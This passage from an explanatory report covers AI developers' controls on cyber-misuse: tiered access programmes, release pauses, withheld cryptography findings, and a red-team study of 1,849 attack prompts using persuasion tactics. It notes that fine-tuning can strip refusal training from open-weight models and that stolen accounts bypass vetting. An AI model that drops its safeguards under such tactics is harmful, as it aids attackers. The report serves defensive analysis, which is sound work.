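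|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to intrusions, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

Individuals have to show government identification. A penetration-testing firm needs evidence such as a professional accreditation or credit for a recently catalogued vulnerability. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier together with the US government. With some exemptions, it keeps data from users in the programme to check for misuse. It forbids extortion and denial-of-service attacks in every tier.

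Users approved by the programme may still be blocked from doing permitted work. Reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand, and independent researchers can't apply for that tier. Approving users also doesn't stop someone from misusing a stolen account, which is presumably one reason Anthropic requires strong login security.

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI fine-tuned for defensive security and added for approved users. It refuses fewer legitimate requests and can analyse compiled programs, a task Opus 5 blocks by default. Defenders often need this because malware rarely comes with its source code.

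At the time, Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was trying to make its tools more widely available to defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In May, OpenAI announced a limited preview of another specialised model in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

The two companies' programmes have since become more alike. By August OpenAI had two access tiers. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes them as Daybreak Blue, for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, which also covers offensive tasks. The clearest remaining difference is that OpenAI trains some models specifically for security and limits who can use them, whereas Anthropic avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks and varies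 the safeguards around its general models.

### What happens with a downloaded model

In September 2026 Oathout and colleagues gave six models 1,849 prompts written by people to elicit help with cyberattacks. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for persuading a model to cooperate. A language model judged each response and counted it as a violation if it was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on.

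An open-weight model had the most violations, on 44% of prompts, or about 814. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the two best stayed below 1%, or at most 18 prompts.

The gap is too large to be explained by the judge's errors. But each prompt was a single message, while real attackers often work with an agent over many steps, and the Scale team recommends testing models that way. A response can also be specific and still not work. Scale sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in showing that models need it. The results also don't measure how much each model has learned, because a model that has learned a great deal but refuses gets the same score as one that has learned nothing.

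For an open-weight model, 44% is also only a starting point, because fine-tuning can undo its refusal training. A probe works only if whoever runs the model also runs the probe, and someone running a downloaded copy has no account that the company could verify or close. A company that releases weights can therefore use classifiers and a verification programme like Anthropic's on its own hosted service, but cannot enforce them on downloaded copies.

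### Holding back models and discoveries

A company that relies on controlling how its models are used has to wait if its controls aren't ready. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Axios reported that OpenAI still planned a broad release but would at first limit the strongest security abilities to trusted testers.

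Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It doesn't affect models that are already available. Anthropic has separately delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that this delay was not a response to any particular incident.

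The pause costs Anthropic sales and leaves its competitors free to release what they like, so it has the same weakness as a filter that only one developer uses. Amodei proposes legislation that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. A national law would bind every developer in one country, but not those elsewhere.

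Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of training data by not publishing it. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

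Anthropic had been more open in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gave details of attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, which is probably why the company was willing to publish them.

Withholding a discovery does something no filter can: it keeps the discovery out of every developer's training data, including that of open-weight models, because crawlers can't collect what nobody has published. Ordinary software flaws can rarely be withheld for long, because administrators need to know what to update and the patch itself shows what was wrong. Cryptography is unusual in that defenders can protect themselves without learning about the weakness. They can switch to the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics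 and, according to Anthropic, don't have this weakness.

But secrecy can't stop other people from making the same discovery, because the weaknesses are in the mathematics. Two companies have already found some independently. Both plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.
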